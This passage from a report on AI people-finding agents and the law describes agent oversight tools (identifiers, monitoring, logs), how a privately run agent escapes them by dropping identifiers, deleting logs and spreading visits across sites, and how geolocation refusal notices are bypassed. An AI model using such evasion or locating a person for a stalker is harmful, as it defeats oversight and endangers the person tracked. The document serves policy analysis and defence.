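In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examine three ways to make agents easier to oversee. An identifier attached to an agent's requests shows a website that an agent is visiting, and possibly which one and on whose behalf. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks forbidden actions as they happen. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later connect an action to a person. Real-time monitoring can work without stored logs, which matters to customers who want confidentiality.

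All three are easiest for a company that runs agents for others, because it already sees the agents' inputs and outputs. Few companies document much of this. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. They found no sign that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI, and only one signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify where they come from. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may do more than their documentation shows.

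Model providers can also close accounts, as OpenAI did in the surveillance cases. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that people who misuse AI rarely use only one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. A ban may therefore interrupt only one stage.

If Ben runs the agent at home, there is no account to close, and he can leave out the identifier and delete the log. If he rents computers, the company that owns them might notice the agent, but Chan and colleagues expect such detection to work for deployments large enough to stand out, and a search for one person is small. The websites the agent visits also keep records, but if it reads one page on each of 40 sites, each site records only one ordinary visit. Only an investigator who already suspects Ben would have reason to combine the 40 records.

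A complete log of what someone's agent has looked up can also harm that person, because it reveals a great deal about them. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse such logs. They suggest collecting more information only where the activity is riskier, and limiting who can see records that identify users.

### What websites can block

The sites that hold the information are in a better position, because even an agent on a private computer has to send them requests. Many publish a file called robots.txt, which lists automated visitors by name and what each may read. Visitors can ignore the file, and it works only on those that give a name.

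Amazon ran into both problems in September 2026, when Meta released a shopping agent called Muse. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Amazon used its robots.txt file to tell 99 named agents to stay out of the whole site, but Muse gave no name and its activity looked like the shopper's own. Amazon blocked it anyway and told shoppers that unauthorised agents broke the conditions they had accepted. A site can therefore stop an agent it recognises. Muse had a large company behind it and many users. Ben's agent would be far harder to recognise, because it could visit a few pages at the speed of a human reader.

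Sites are becoming stricter. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that page requests triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, and that one large network now blocks agents by default from pages with advertising on new domains. It also describes proposals for agents to sign their requests. A signature would help an honest agent prove who runs it, but Ben's agent could leave its requests unsigned. To exclude it for that reason, a site would have to turn away every unsigned visitor, including people using ordinary browsers. Chan and colleagues add that if useful sites admitted only certified agents, people would come under pressure to use the few companies that supply them.

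Requiring visitors to log in and limiting who can see a profile do not depend on recognising agents. These measures also hide the profile from old friends and possible employers, and they do nothing about copies that other people have made.

### Protecting photographs before they are posted

Ben's former partner can also try to remove the information herself. For *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that locates photographs using existing models, reverse image search and other tools, and then tested four defences against it. The first prints a visible notice on the picture saying that geolocation is prohibited. Another adds false place names, a third inserts small symbols meant to disturb the model's reasoning, and the last alters the location data stored in the file. These are the results for OpenAI's o3 model without the agent's extra tools:

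| Defence | Correct country | Correct city | No location given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27% | 33% |
| Visible notice | 6% | 4% | 94% |
| False place names | 39% | 27% | 15% |
| Small symbols | 49% | 29% | 14% |
| Altered file data | 52% | 27% | 30% |

Only the notice gave much protection. With false place names, the model named the wrong country in 46% of cases, up from 17%, but it still identified the right city as often as before. Altering the file data made no clear difference because the models worked from the picture itself.

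The full agent gave no location for 84% of pictures with the notice, up from 21% without it, so it located at most 16% of them. However, the notice spoils the picture, and it works by prompting the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models that developers had trained to refuse some requests. Ben could use a model that does not refuse, or crop out the notice, and their experiment does not show how well the defence would work in either case.

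Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the location clues instead. Their system, *GeoCloak*, relies on the fact that the most revealing detail is often one viewers barely notice, such as a small floor sign in Khmer that places a picture in Cambodia. One model lists the clues and guesses the location. A second replaces a sign, erases an object, adds a misleading detail or applies faint noise meant to confuse image models. The system undoes any edit that changes the picture too much. It repeats the process until the first model can no longer name the right country, or for up to 20 attempts.

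Wu and colleagues ran 11 combinations of model and method on 1,779 photographs from 108 countries. On average, these found the right city for 41.2% of the original pictures and 9.9% of the protected ones. With two earlier defences that add only noise, the averages were 19.7% and 24.5%. One of the 11 was GeoVista, a small model trained by RL to locate photographs with tools, which is close to what Ben might build. Protection cut its success rate from 35.2% to 11.1%. The researchers left out pictures dominated by famous landmarks because they assumed that people who post those want to show where they are.

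The protection still works when attackers run the model on their own machines, because it does not depend on the model refusing. Attackers who knew about the protection did somewhat better. Telling five models to ignore clues that might be fake raised their success on protected pictures from 11.1% to 15.9%. Training a model on protected pictures raised its success from 6.4% to 11.3%, less than half of the 24.5% it achieved on the original pictures.

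Two raters compared 100 protected pictures with the originals and gave them 4.43 out of 5 for overall quality, against about 2.6 for the noise-only defences. The median picture took 8.3 minutes and cost $0.32 to protect. A protected picture can look natural but still be false, because the system may have changed the name on a shop sign. That hardly matters in a holiday picture, but it would make the picture useless as evidence or journalism. The user must also give the system the true location, and the companies whose models it uses receive that location unless the user runs open-weight models privately.

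The remaining 9.9% matters more for someone who posts often. If each protected picture independently had that chance of revealing the city, five pictures would give a 41% chance that at least one did, about the same as one unprotected picture. Pictures from one neighbourhood share clues, so the chances are not independent. Ben also would not know which answer was right, though he could guess if the same city kept coming up.

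### How far this extends to text

Neither study tested text, but the experiments on identifying anonymous writers suggest that the easy measures fail there too. Lermen and colleagues' agents still identified most of the Hacker News users after names and links were removed from their profiles, because the remaining content contained enough clues.

A system like GeoCloak could in principle try to identify a writer, make the most revealing detail vaguer and try again. "My shift at the children's hospital in Leeds" might become "my shift at work". These edits would probably harm text more than pictures, because a street sign is usually in the background, whereas a writer mentions the hospital because the story is about it. The clues may also be spread over years of posts, including other people's replies, so a tool that checked one post at a time would miss the combination.

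### Data protection and the ban on scraping faces

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including information on public web pages. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data needs one of six legal grounds. Without the person's consent, a people-finding firm would probably rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6. The firm would have to show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh its interest. Contextual integrity involves a similar weighing, but under the GDPR a regulator or court can review the result.

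Article 5 also limits the controller to specified purposes and to the data those purposes require. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, and lists location and movements among its examples, so an agent that works out where someone lives is profiling them. Profiling is not illegal in itself, but under Article 21 a person can object to profiling based on legitimate interests, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Article 22 sets a stricter rule for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but finding an address is probably not such a decision.

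Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. A firm that copied millions of faces so that customers could search them would break this rule. But the ban does not cover most of the methods that would help Ben. Searching for one named woman is not indiscriminate, and an agent can use the buildings in a photograph to work out where it was taken without a database of faces.

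### Stalking and unauthorised access

In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 makes stalking a crime. The Act's examples of stalking include following someone, spying on them and monitoring their use of the internet. The offence requires a course of conduct that amounts to harassment and that the offender knows or ought to know is harassment. A course of conduct means conduct on at least two occasions, so a single secret search would not normally be enough. The maximum sentence is ten years if the stalking causes fear of violence or serious distress.

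United States federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2261A) also requires a pattern of at least two acts. It covers anyone who uses the internet with intent to harass, intimidate or injure a person, or to watch them for such a purpose, if the conduct causes fear of serious harm or could reasonably be expected to cause substantial distress. Because expected distress is enough, a prosecutor may be able to act before the victim finds out.

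Laws on computer access apply if the agent gets past a barrier. Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, logging in to a former partner's email without permission is a crime, whether a person or an agent types the password. The Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for such a crime.

The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a website can revoke another company's access even if users have given that company their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Amazon relied on this ruling when it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops for users. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August.

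Because of how Comet works, the appeals court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity and receives instructions in return, while only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether the access was authorised, or whether a developer with tighter control over its agent might count as accessing a site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity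 Clear Dismissal Bid*.

### A people-finding agent and a stalker

Suppose a French firm uses stored web pages about real individuals to train an agent to find people. It licenses the agent to an English company, which runs searches on its own servers for paying customers. Ben, who lives in England, buys a search for his former partner, receives her new address and waits outside her home on three evenings.

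The French firm is a controller for the training data, and the GDPR applies to it wherever those individuals live. The firm needs a legal ground for using the data, should assess the risks beforehand, and must tell the individuals what it is doing unless that would take disproportionate effort. It could avoid most of these duties by training on data about invented people. Whether the finished model contains personal data is unsettled. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised those regulators to decide this case by case, according to how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

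It is also unclear whether the firm owes the woman anything for Ben's search, which it neither ran nor knew about. If she lived in the EU, she might try a product liability claim, because a revised directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. No court has yet decided such a case, and she would have to show both that an agent that finds people for anyone who pays is defective and that the firm is liable even though Ben chose to stalk her.

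The English company has the clearest duties. It is a controller for each search under the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, which keeps the main rules described above. Its interest in selling addresses would weigh little against the safety of a woman in hiding, so it should ask why Ben wants her address and check his answer. Article 14 also requires a controller that obtains someone's data from other sources to inform that person, at the latest when it first discloses the data to someone else. The company would therefore have to tell the woman about the search by the time it gave Ben her address. It would find it hard to argue that contacting her takes disproportionate effort, because it would have just found her address.

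If Ben had written that she was hiding from him and the company had sold him the address anyway, it might be guilty of helping him stalk her. The 1997 Act treats a harasser's conduct as also that of anyone who helps, and judges the helper by what was foreseeable at the time. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knowingly helped, which would be harder if it had only ignored vague warning signs. The ruling on Perplexity would do little to help the company in an American court, because the company's own servers visit the websites.

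Ben's liability for stalking is the clearest part of the case. He watched her home three times, and the search he bought is evidence that he planned it. Whether he broke data protection law is less clear, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly, and in 2014 it refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. It is unsettled whether the exception covers a private search for one person. Even if Ben is exempt, the company is not, because the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for private use.

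If Ben trains and runs the agent himself, nobody else has a duty to question him or warn her. The AI Act places no duties on people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and he may also be exempt from the GDPR. That leaves the laws on stalking and computer access, which apply mainly after he has acted.

### Controls on developers or on conduct

The argument for controlling developers is that the law on conduct comes too late. English stalking law, for example, usually requires a second incident and a victim who has noticed. A few firms may supply thousands of customers, and a regulator can find a firm, inspect its records and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover before any customer stalks someone. The argument is stronger for dangerous biological knowledge, because punishing an attacker cannot undo the attack.

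Those who prefer to regulate conduct reply that the harm depends on facts a developer cannot know. Anna and Ben could use identical models, and a rule strict enough to stop Ben's agent would also stop Anna from tracing heirs. A law against stalking applies whether the stalker uses a trained agent, a prompted one or a hired investigator, and lawmakers need not revise it for each new technique. EFF, an American digital rights group, made a related point in support of Perplexity, arguing that users, rather than the maker, operate the tool. Controls on developers also do little about models that people have already downloaded.

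The people-finding case suggests that both arguments leave out the company that runs the search. The trainer doesn't know whom Ben will look for, and the police learn of it only afterwards, but the company knows the target's name before it hands over the address. It can ask for a reason, refuse, or warn her. Duties to do these things would not have to restrict what anyone may train, and they would apply equally to a company that used an ordinary prompted model. They would not cover a man who ran his own agent at home. His former partner would then have to rely on the police and on what she had kept off the internet.
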